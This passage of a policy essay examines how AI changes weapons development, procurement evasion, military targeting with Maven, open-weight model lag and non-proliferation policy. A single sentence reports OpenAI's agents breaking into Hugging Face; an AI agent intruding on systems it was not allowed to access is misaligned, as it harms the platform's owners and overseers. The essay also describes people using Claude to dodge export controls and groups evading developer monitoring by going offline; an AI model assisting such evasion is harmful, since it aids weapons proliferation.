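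AI that helps engineers probably matters more for adapting drones than for making them. A manufacturer can copy one program onto a million drones, so programming is a tiny share of the labour in mass production. But Ukrainian companies have about six months before Russia finds a countermeasure, and then they need something new. Faster programming helps a lot on that schedule if someone at the front can test the result. An armed group with the same AI and the same parts, but no war to test them in, would improve its drones more slowly.

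Sidley goes much further and imagines an AI agent that plans a mass drone attack on a country, orders the drones and runs the operation with hardly any people. Sidley calls this possible with existing technology but cites no test of it. Somebody would still have to receive, store and arm a very large number of drones without attracting attention.

### Simulation in place of tests

AI may ease the shortage of tests more than the shortage of materials. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new rocket has 12 hidden faults and that each failed launch reveals one of them. The thirteenth launch would succeed, but a group with only eight rockets would run out first. If a simulator found seven of the faults beforehand, the sixth launch would succeed. AI makes such a simulator easier to build because it can write much of it.

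Bajema and Zarka warn that variation in equipment and surroundings often makes a digital design fail in practice. To make a simulator realistic, engineers need measurements of how a real motor burns or how much batches of parts differ, and most of these come from earlier tests. A state with decades of test records can therefore build a much better simulator than a group with one failed launch, even if both use the same AI.

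Simulation also catches the easy faults first, so the failures that remain for real launches are likely to be harder to explain. A group that can afford six launches instead of thirteen will want good instruments and an experienced test engineer at each one.

### Buying restricted goods

Anthropic describes a Russian user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to find suppliers, write to them in English, Chinese and Russian, draft tender documents, and track prices for about 40 items per tender. The goods included sensors, several thousand solar wafers of the kind used in space, and oxygen equipment for aircrews. In briefings to a director, the user stated that the aim was to get around European trade controls.

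According to Anthropic, this automated work that would have taken a procurement clerk a great deal of time, but that doesn't necessarily mean the design bureau got more goods. The bureau could get them only if sellers accepted the orders and officials didn't stop them. Anthropic mentions one order that the user described as already shipped, but it doesn't say how many of the others arrived.

A small group with nobody who can write a convincing business letter in Chinese might gain more from the same help than a Moscow design bureau does. Export controls work partly by making purchases slow and tedious, and AI makes it much easier to approach another fifty suppliers after the first fifty refuse. But this help adds little where restricted goods are already easy to buy, and buyers were evading controls before AI could help them. *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (The Maritime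 Executive, 2025) reports that United Nations experts found sanctions relatively ineffective at limiting the Houthis' ability to buy equipment.

The case is also hard for AI companies to handle, because each request looked like ordinary business. A company that blocked every request for a price quotation would lose many legitimate customers. Governments may be better able to spot the pattern because, as Allison and Herzog note, they can use AI to compare trade, financial and shipping records.

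### Secrecy with a smaller staff

A smaller team makes a project easier to keep secret. If each member has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing the project, a team of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of exposure within a year and a team of 50 has a 39 per cent chance. For a clandestine programme, this added secrecy could matter more than the savings on wages.

AI does much less to hide a factory. Researchers for The Century Foundation used satellite data to measure night-time light from six sites in northern Yemen where the Houthis probably make or store weapons. The light began to increase in 2020 and rose fastest between 2023 and 2025, when seizures of components also rose. Using AI can also expose a project, as it did for the Russian buyer and the Yemeni cell, unless the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

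### Removing one shortage and meeting the next

A sceptic could argue that AI will change little even if it replaces engineers, because a group with enough programmers may still lack motors, a production line, money or a place to test. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed also said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. The sceptic's objection is close to decisive for nuclear weapons, because a state without fissile material gains almost nothing from a better designer.

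The usual reply is that a patron already supplies some groups with the inputs they would otherwise run short of next. Such a group resembles the one in the opening example, which has motors for 30 rockets but engineers for only 10. If AI made up for the missing engineers, the group could triple its output before it ran out of motors.

The Houthi case supports this reply only in part, because Iran has sent people as well as parts. A patron willing to smuggle missile motors into a country can usually smuggle in an engineer too, and an experienced engineer is probably more useful in a workshop than a chatbot. AI matters more when the hardware arrives without the people. This can happen when a patron can't get its advisers into the country or doesn't want them found there, or when a group buys from a commercial supplier, which has no reason to send anyone to help with assembly.

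The parts from China suggest that the Houthis are moving towards replacing Iranian kits with parts they choose and order themselves. Wolf-Christian Paes, a former member of the UN panel on Yemen, warns in Gornall's *The supply chains and gaps in export controls* (2026) that cutting off Iranian supplies alone might not end the threat. If the Houthis do make this change, they will need more engineers of their own, and AI could then make a larger difference to their missile programme than it seems to have made so far.

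## Established militaries: fewer staff or more output

The United States already has the engineers, factories and test ranges that the Houthis have to get from others. AI can still save labour there, allowing the country to either employ fewer people or do more with the same number. The most quoted figure for smaller teams comes from the US Army.

### Twenty people or two thousand

The Maven Smart System is software that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It puts satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one map and uses AI to mark possible targets. A user can then compare the aircraft or guns that could strike a target and send a request up the chain of command. The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

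Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which is widely seen as the most efficient in American history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's gains but only repeats the claim.

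The two numbers seem to count different things. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, puts the staff of the whole air operations centre at 1,966 just after the war began. This is probably the source of the 2,000, although Probasco doesn't cite one. The centre ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 flights in a month, including refuelling, transport and rescue missions. The cell that dealt with urgent targets was a "25-person team", according to Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an air force article from the time.

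Comparing one cell with the other gives a reduction from 25 people to 20, a factor of 1.25 instead of 100. Even the factor of 1.25 is uncertain, because Orban doesn't say whether the 25 worked one shift or covered the whole day. If there were two shifts of 25, the factor would be 2.5.

A fair comparison between the 2003 cell and the corps' 20 people would include the support staff on both sides or on neither. The cell relied on the rest of its centre and had to clear attacks with the other planners there. The corps' team relied on outsiders too. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped to develop Maven. Company engineers sat with the soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the system and collected their complaints. Other people ran the satellites and fired the weapons. Probasco doesn't say whether the 20 included any of the engineers.

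It is also unclear on what measures the corps matched the 2003 operation, because Probasco gives no figures for speed, accuracy or the number of targets. The 2003 operation carried out 842 missions against urgent or mobile targets in 30 days of war, about 28 a day, whereas Scarlet Dragon used simulations and live fire at practice targets. The 2003 team also had to estimate the harm to civilians before a strike (Stutz, 2003, *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*), and Probasco doesn't say how much of that work the exercises included.

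Without an error rate for the team of 20, nobody can tell whether it did the same job as the larger team. In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the corps. The smaller team did not necessarily make more mistakes, because soldiers review what the software marks, and some switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

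The comparison may well be the corps' own view of its performance. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched one development exercise, and received data and access from the corps under a formal agreement.

A large saving is still plausible for part of the work. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. By Amdahl's law, the same people could do up to 33 times as much if software made the collecting instant. Cukor has an obvious stake in the project, and the percentages sound like a rough impression. But another Pentagon official has described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems, the sort of work software removes easily. Much of that saving comes from connecting databases, which doesn't need AI.

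### Maven in the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) puts the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000. Steckler also cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

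The official's figures are for targets processed, not strikes. Strikes averaged about 340 a day (13,000 targets in 38 days), far below 5,000. If the higher figure is right, something else was limiting strikes, such as aircraft, missiles, commanders' time or a lack of targets worth hitting. Speeding up targeting further would then add few strikes.

In the 2003 war, American and allied aircraft and missiles hit about 19,900 aim points in 30 days without Maven. Most of those strikes supported ground troops or took place in zones where aircraft hunted for targets. The remaining 4,300 or so averaged 144 a day. The daily average in Iran is about 2.4 times as high, and the real increase is probably larger because one target can have several aim points. The gain looks substantial, but the tenfold figure describes an exceptional first day.

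More strikes also don't necessarily produce better results, just as more lines of code don't necessarily produce better software. Steckler writes that the faster bombing has brought neither strategic success nor a change in how the United States fights.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken minutes with Maven, compared with hours of staff work in earlier wars. The military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown walls between it and the neighbouring base since about 2017. An analyst noted changes to the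 site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

The same officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN's account, summarised in SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, puts more of the blame on commanders. It says the targeting systems did carry warnings that some records were old, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. In October the Pentagon was planning to hold its own report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

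A team without AI could have made the same mistake from the same record. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. AI probably contributed to the Minab error mainly by speeding up the process, which left people less time to notice that something was wrong, and because some of them trusted it. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, made a similar point months earlier. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that people are becoming less able to cross-check.

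Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the number of Pentagon civilian-harm specialists, whose job was to check targets, by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school site, and it is unclear whether a review would have saved it. If each review took an hour, to use an invented figure, ten specialists would need 100 hours each to cover 1,000 targets, and one would need 1,000 hours. Even the full team would have struggled to keep up with lists that Maven helps to produce in minutes.

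Anthropic's engineers had the same problem when AI began writing code faster than they could review it, and Palantir has responded in a similar way. It has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

### A test vehicle designed with AI

The Genesis Mission, a White House initiative led by the Department of Energy, connects the supercomputers of the American nuclear weapons laboratories and applies AI to the government's classified data. One of its aims is to improve warhead designs and speed up production. In War on the Rocks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, describes an early result called Aires Tide. It is a flight test vehicle, not a weapon, and it measures the conditions a weapon would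 meet on its way to a target.

Engineers gave the specifications to a commercial AI model running on a classified supercomputer, and the model generated thousands of initial designs. Simulations on another supercomputer narrowed these down. The engineers then refined the design with the model, and people made the final choice and checked it against the requirements. A 3D printer made the body in one run, with the smaller sections nested inside the larger ones.

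The administrator says that this approach can produce systems in a fraction of the usual time and at a fraction of the usual cost. Test vehicles normally cost $1 million to $2 million each, and the essay suggests "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in the cost of a flight test. But it attributes that reduction to developing the vehicle in-house, so the figure doesn't measure AI's contribution. It also attributes a large time saving to printing, because the printer made all the body sections at once instead of one after another.

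Two comparisons would help separate the effects of AI and printing. The laboratories could print a vehicle that engineers had designed with ordinary software, and they could build the AI's design by conventional methods. If the first took nearly as little time and money as Aires Tide, printing would explain most of the savings. AI and printing may also be more useful together, since a printer can make shapes that would be slow or impossible to machine, and an AI model can search through many such shapes.

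The essay claims that combining the two avoids the old problem of "sparse engineering talent", and it calls a machine the vehicle's principal designer. This seems too strong. Laboratory engineers wrote the specifications, took part in every round of refinement and validated the result. A team from industry also spent most of a year getting the model to work on the classified computer. Later projects can reuse that installation, so they should need less labour, but the first one had support from some of the world's best-staffed laboratories and fastest computers.

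Aires Tide may affect testing more than design staffing. The laboratories depend on the armed services' crowded schedule of test flights, and a cheaper vehicle of their own lets them test more freely. The agency wants to speed up planned warhead upgrades and devise new weapons beyond the current programme, so it would use the savings to take on more projects. The administrator doesn't present them as a way to employ fewer people.

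### Why the savings may stay small

Steckler, who served as an army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to AI in the US military and uses autonomous drones as the main example. The last column of the table gives each barrier's likely effect on staffing.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect on staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image-recognition models small enough to run on a drone do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | People still have to fly the drones |
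| Cultural inertia | The army paired helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units had stopped taking the drones on deployments | Staff keep working on tools that don't help |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme aimed for thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Contracts and approvals set the pace |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Old jobs continue beside new ones |
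| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and other parts | Faster design doesn't supply the parts |
| Testing and evaluation | Testing takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons | Test staff are still needed |
| Integration | Drone pilots in Ukraine need about three months' training to be minimally effective | New tools need trained users |
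| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Somebody has to decide |

Testing costs limit how much AI can save. If testing costs stayed the same and AI made the rest of development free, the cost of development would fall by a factor of about 4.8 for an aircraft and 6.7 for a guided weapon. The actual savings would be much smaller because other parts of development also need physical work.

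These barriers are stronger evidence that savings will come slowly than that they will stay small. Steckler considers autonomous drones one of the hardest cases and says software-only tools are easier to build and scale, though they face some of the same obstacles. Maven overcame most of these barriers within nine years. Steckler also expects that a major war would weaken most of them, though building factories and training units would still take time.

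In one of the study's examples, SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. But the company had reverse-engineered an Iranian drone, and Steckler doesn't credit AI with the speed. Copying a simple design may have reduced the number of engineers needed by more than an AI model would have.

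The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a more general argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a way to make predictions with few resources, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. A military decision also requires data to predict from and judgement about what matters, including how much risk to civilians is acceptable. When prediction takes fewer resources, an organisation makes more predictions, and good data and sound judgement become more valuable.

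They expect automation to work where the data are good and people can state in advance what they want. They warn of premature automation where the goal is clear but the data are poor. Minab fits the second case well, because the order to hit Revolutionary Guard sites was clear enough but the record of which buildings were Guard sites was wrong.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before large language models came into wide use. Maven's users can now ask a model to interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action, which looks closer to judgement than labelling a photograph does. A model may therefore take over some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to keep. Their argument also doesn't establish how many people a military needs, because judgement can become more important while the number of people exercising it stays the same, or even falls, if commanders accept less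 of it. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams show that a government can remove people who exercise judgement just as AI increases the need for it.

### What happened to staff numbers

Several groups of staff have shrunk or grown since 2025, but the accounts of the cuts don't attribute them to AI.

| Group | Change | Connection with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon civilian workforce | Down roughly 8% in 2025 | None given | Steckler |
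| Pentagon testing office | Staff cut of nearly 74% ordered in May 2025 | None given | Steckler |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Down about 90%, to fewer than 20 | None given | Los Angeles Times |
| Maven users | More than 20,000 in May 2025, perhaps 80,000 a year later | Wider use of the system, not new jobs | CSIS |
| Ukrainian drone pilots | More than 50,000 trained in 2025 | AI helps their drones but hasn't replaced them | Steckler |

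The largest proportional cuts fell on people who test weapons or look for mistakes. AI makes that work more necessary, so it would be odd to say AI made these cuts possible. Central Command later refilled a few of its civilian-harm posts, according to SAN.

Some work has also moved to contractors. The Los Angeles Times reports that former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some at Central Command's headquarters, where they help keep Maven running. A count of uniformed staff and civil servants would not include them. Militaries also seldom publish the size of a targeting cell, so a reduction could easily have gone unreported.

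Ukraine's drone pilots show how AI can save labour without reducing staff. According to a CSIS study that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. For 70 drones to reach their targets, pilots now need to fly about 90 to 100, down from 350 to 700. Ukraine has kept recruiting pilots instead of using that gain to employ fewer, because it is fighting for survival and has no shortage of targets.

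The American evidence is similar. The best-documented changes are a higher rate of strikes and less staff time per target, and there is no comparable evidence that AI has shrunk any targeting team. AI therefore seems so far to have increased the output of strong militaries, and much of the gain depends on whether people can still check the work.

The labour saving still matters. If the Pentagon could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, preparing 1,000 in a day by the old methods would have taken about ten times the staff, and it might not have found that many people. Even in 2003, only about 43 per cent of the people in the air operations centre had been formally trained to work in one.

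## Whether the gap between strong and weak narrows, and what spreads

The fourth premise is that weak actors gain more from AI than strong ones do. The American military has used AI to hit more targets, not to manage with fewer people, and an armed group with similar models would probably also use them to do more. If both gain, the gap between them may hardly change, but the weaker one may still become able to do something it couldn't before.

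Suppose a state has 10,000 engineers, an armed group has 20, and AI triples the output of both. The state now has the equivalent of 30,000 engineers and the group 60, so the state's advantage is still 500 to 1. But if a certain guided rocket takes at least 50 engineers to build, the group can now build it, which it couldn't before.

The gap narrows only if the group's multiplier is larger than the state's. The group needs a multiplier of at least 2.5 to get its rocket, because 20 × 2.5 = 50, and the state's multiplier doesn't affect this. The table shows what happens when the multipliers differ.

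| State's multiplier | Group's multiplier | State's advantage | Group's equivalent engineers | Can the group build the rocket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 500 to 1 | 60 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 60 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 1,500 to 1 | 40 | No |
| 1.5 | 2 | 375 to 1 | 40 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 250 to 1 | 80 | Yes |

If AI multiplies the state's capability by 6 and the group's by 3, the ratio between them doubles, but the group can now build its rocket. If it multiplies them by 1.5 and 2, the gap narrows, but the group still can't build one. A forecast that AI will favour strong states therefore doesn't rule out proliferation.

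The state's multiplier matters again if the two are enemies, because the state can raise the threshold. If it uses its extra engineers to improve its air defences, a rocket that can get through them might take 70 engineers to build instead of 50. The group, with the equivalent of 60 engineers, could then hit an undefended town but not a defended base.

### What an innovation demands of those who adopt it

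The best-known theory of who benefits from a new military technology is adoption capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed before the current generation of AI. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains that an innovation's financial and organisational demands influence how fast it spreads and whom it helps. The financial demands depend on the hardware's price and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational demands are high if the innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

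Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so good at using battleships that it first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. All three navies could afford carriers, so the difference was organisational.

Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improved many weapons without being weapons themselves, and described two possible outcomes. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. If the most important uses came from secret defence research, or needed more computing power than most countries could afford, rich countries would extend their lead. In a separate essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leaned towards the first outcome because AI is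 general-purpose, which he expected to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas.

The 2018 article was about narrow AI, such as programs that play one game or label images, which a military would have to build into its own systems. Today's AI agents do general engineering work and are available by subscription. A small group can start using one without creating a department or retraining an officer corps. A defence ministry can afford the subscription but faces the barriers that Steckler found in the American military. The theory therefore seems to predict that small groups will adopt AI sooner, while large militaries may eventually gain more if they manage to reorganise.

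Small groups still face some of the organisational demands. Boko Haram set up special units and brought in foreign trainers before most of its commanders could benefit. Scholars also disagree about what makes an armed group flexible. Horowitz used its age as a guide, while critics of the theory prefer its size. By either measure, a new cell of 20 people should adapt more easily than a ministry.

### The argument that AI levels the field

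The case that AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak is that it will make some weapons cheaper to develop and will itself keep getting cheaper, as Choussat argues in *AI and Cheap Weapons*. Development costs should fall most for weapons whose main cost is expertise. Hacking tools require almost nothing but expertise, and Choussat puts biological weapons in the same group. Nuclear weapons would still require enrichment and heavy industry even if the technical advice were free.

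This division fits the evidence on hacking and fissile material, but it is less convincing for biology. Choussat's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but, in Choussat's account, failed with biological weapons because its members didn't understand them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on secrecy and interruptions, and one of Choussat's footnotes supports her. The sect had once made much purer nerve gas than it used in the Tokyo subway, but it destroyed the plant after a spill because its leaders feared the police would find out. Better technical advice might have prevented the spill, but it wouldn't have removed the fear of discovery.

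The fall in the price of AI is easier to document. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Three years ago, processing a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models work with) at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $20. It now costs about 40 cents.

A lower price also helps rich states, which can now buy fifty times as much AI for the same money. Cheap AI narrows the gap between strong and weak only if the first few thousand dollars' worth helps much more than the next few million. That is probably true of a simple guidance program, which needs a limited amount of work. It is less true of hard problems, such as the longer hacking tasks that one model could complete only with a larger budget.

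### The argument that the strong pull further ahead

Strong states can run more copies of a model and give them better data, such as measurements of real radars or records from decades of missile tests. They also have test ranges where they can check whether the results work, and some have access to models that developers don't sell to the public. Anthropic quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

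Some of the largest gains may also be in fields that weak actors can't enter. Anthropic expects algorithms that are better at sensing and responding to their surroundings to matter in space and undersea warfare as well as for drones. An armed group can download such an algorithm, but it has no satellite or submarine to run it on. Similarly, Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to make full use of the lead.

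A head start doesn't necessarily grow, however. Suppose that the state's multiplier doubles every d months and that the group gets the same models L months later. The state's advantage is then

500 × 2^(L/d)

If the multiplier doubles every year, a four-month delay raises the advantage from 500:1 to about 630:1. If it doubles every four months, the same delay raises the advantage to 1,000:1. In both cases, the advantage then stops growing.

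The lead compounds only if the state's multiplier also grows faster than the group's, for instance because the state uses its AI to build better AI. If the state's multiplier doubles every year and the group's doubles every two years, they reach 16 and 4 after four years, and the state's advantage is 2,000 to 1. The group still passes the equivalent of 50 engineers in just over two and a half years.

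### How far open-weight models lag

For a group that can't get or doesn't want an account with an AI company, the delay L is roughly how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Several organisations have estimated this lag by checking how long ago the best closed model could do what an open one can do now. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates for different skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, which uses METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives the newest figures, from a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

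| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| General, on the day of release | December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 | HeadTopics |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
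| Understanding furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |

The estimates agree fairly well, but the true lag is probably longer than the general figures suggest. Raschka's figures show the lag at its shortest, because it grows after each open model's release until the next one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public data and 8 to 10 months on tests with private data. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking then, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

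It is also uncertain whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models. American companies also accuse Chinese developers of training on the output of American models, and a developer that relies on copying can get close to the leader but will find it hard to overtake.

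A delay of four to eight months makes little difference to a rocket project that takes years. It matters more in hacking, where defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws.

Not every group can run the best open-weight model, though. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips and, according to Tom's Hardware, describes it as open but "not runnable by most who hold it". On a widely used index of general ability, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A group can rent access to the large model, but the hosting company may be able to see what the group is doing. A group that insists on privacy has to accept a weaker model, perhaps up to a year behind the leaders. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough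 for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

### What has spread so far

Skilled people and components still account for most of the military capability that has spread in recent wars. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) found that human skill has spread from civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war. They have not yet observed AI capabilities spreading in the same way.

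Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but this was after the attacks had risen. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group HTS. This help seems to have made only a modest difference, because HTS had been making its own drones since 2019.

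The same pattern appears among states. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia would hardly need so many foreign workers if software could relieve its labour shortage.

Boko Haram's foreign trainers are a partial exception, because they taught commanders to use AI. Skill with AI can evidently spread in the same way as skill with drones. Kempkey and colleagues think that experience from conflict zones is likely to make attempted attacks more successful, and highly likely to do so as AI improves. They do not estimate the size of this effect, and they assume that armed groups will get capable models.

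An AI model can spread much faster than a skill. A drone instructor can train only a limited number of people at a time, but anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours. Groups can also copy finished software. The simulation tools that the cell in Yemen built with Claude run without Claude, so another group could use them without opening an account. But the recipients would still need somebody who understood rockets well enough to enter the right figures.

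A narrower gap between strong and weak states isn't always more dangerous. Cheap drones and sensors have caused extremely heavy losses in massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and a weak state that can build such weapons may be harder to invade.

### Fewer people to keep quiet

People who refuse to join a secret project can endanger it more than those who join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five programmers whom a group approaches agrees to help, and each one who refuses has a 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities. To recruit ten programmers, the group has to approach 50 people, and there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 who refuse will report it. If AI lets the group manage with two programmers, it has to approach only ten people, and the chance falls to 15 per cent.

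Seeking advice is risky for the same reason. Kempkey and colleagues point out that an AI model can answer a plotter's questions, which a manual can't, without involving a human mentor who could inform on the plotter. This is a real advantage, but it covers only advice, and a plotter may also need someone to supply weapons. In one of their examples, a French extremist planned attacks on mosques, synagogues, bridges and other infrastructure during the 2016 European football championship. He tried to buy weapons and explosives from a Ukrainian soldier, who reported him.

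States also depend on people who might refuse or defect. A government that needs 200 engineers for a banned weapon has to find 200 who are willing or don't know what they are working on. With AI it might need only 50, and could choose the most loyal. This would help least in programmes with large plants, because AI does little to reduce the number of technicians a plant needs, and technicians can also reveal secrets. Mordechai Vanunu, who gave details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, had been a technician at a nuclear site.

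Foreign governments and inspectors look for signs of skilled people at work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Inspectors can also interview scientists and compare their answers. When a project uses fewer experts, fewer scientists stop publishing and inspectors have fewer people to interview.

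The loss is smallest for nuclear weapons, because inspectors mainly look for fissile material and the plants that make it. It could be serious for biological weapons or small missiles, where the equipment often has civilian uses and what people are working on may be the best clue. But a team that works through AI agents writes down nearly everything it wants done, so investigators who get hold of its computers may find a fuller record than interviews would have given them.

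Some non-proliferation policies assume that experts are scarce. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Governments have also imposed sanctions on individual nuclear and missile scientists. Suppose a failing state leaves 100 missile engineers without pay and a civilian programme hires 90 of them. The other ten are too few for a project that needs 20 people, but enough for one that needs eight.

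Such programmes would still be worth having, but they should probably concentrate on different people. AI can already do much of a programmer's work, but it is much worse at replacing an engineer who has run an enrichment plant or worked out why a motor failed on the test stand. If AI removes the other shortages, such engineers will be even more valuable to a clandestine programme.

### Responses and their costs

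AI developers can monitor their users and block dangerous requests, which weakens the premise that AI can do enough of the skilled work. Anthropic has added filters for weapons work since it found the misuse, but expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. Monitoring also requires a company to examine private conversations.

Blocking also hinders defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

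The main objection to monitoring is that users can leave. David Reis of the AI security company Alice told The National that platforms and investigators lose track of a group once it takes its work offline. But a group that changes tools loses time and usually ends up with a weaker model. Reis also notes that several requests may look suspicious together even if none does alone, so companies have a reason to examine whole accounts as well as single messages.

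Developers and governments can also limit who gets the strongest models. This gives trusted organisations a head start, which works against the premise that weak actors gain most. Unless open-weight models fall further behind, the head start lasts only a few months. Limiting access can also drive honest customers away. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the American government's unpredictable decisions about access have encouraged the use of Chinese open-weight models. On one popular marketplace, use of the top American companies' models rose by two-thirds in June 2026, while use of the leading Chinese models tripled. If restrictions send users to models that nobody monitors, governments could end up knowing less than before.

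Open-weight models offer an obvious way around both of these measures, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model after releasing it. A government could close this loophole by requiring tests before release and prohibiting the release of models with dangerous abilities.

Restricting open models would do considerable harm to companies and researchers, who use them to keep data private, study how AI works and save money. In AISI's tests, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with two older Claude models and $1.19 with one Chinese open-weight model. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Such a ban would not have stopped the people who matter most for proliferation, because an armed group could still download the models.

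Both sides have a point about defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Rules would probably help most with models that are exceptionally good at hacking or biology, where a model alone can supply much of what an attacker lacks. They would do less to stop missile programmes, which need fairly ordinary programming that older open models can already do.

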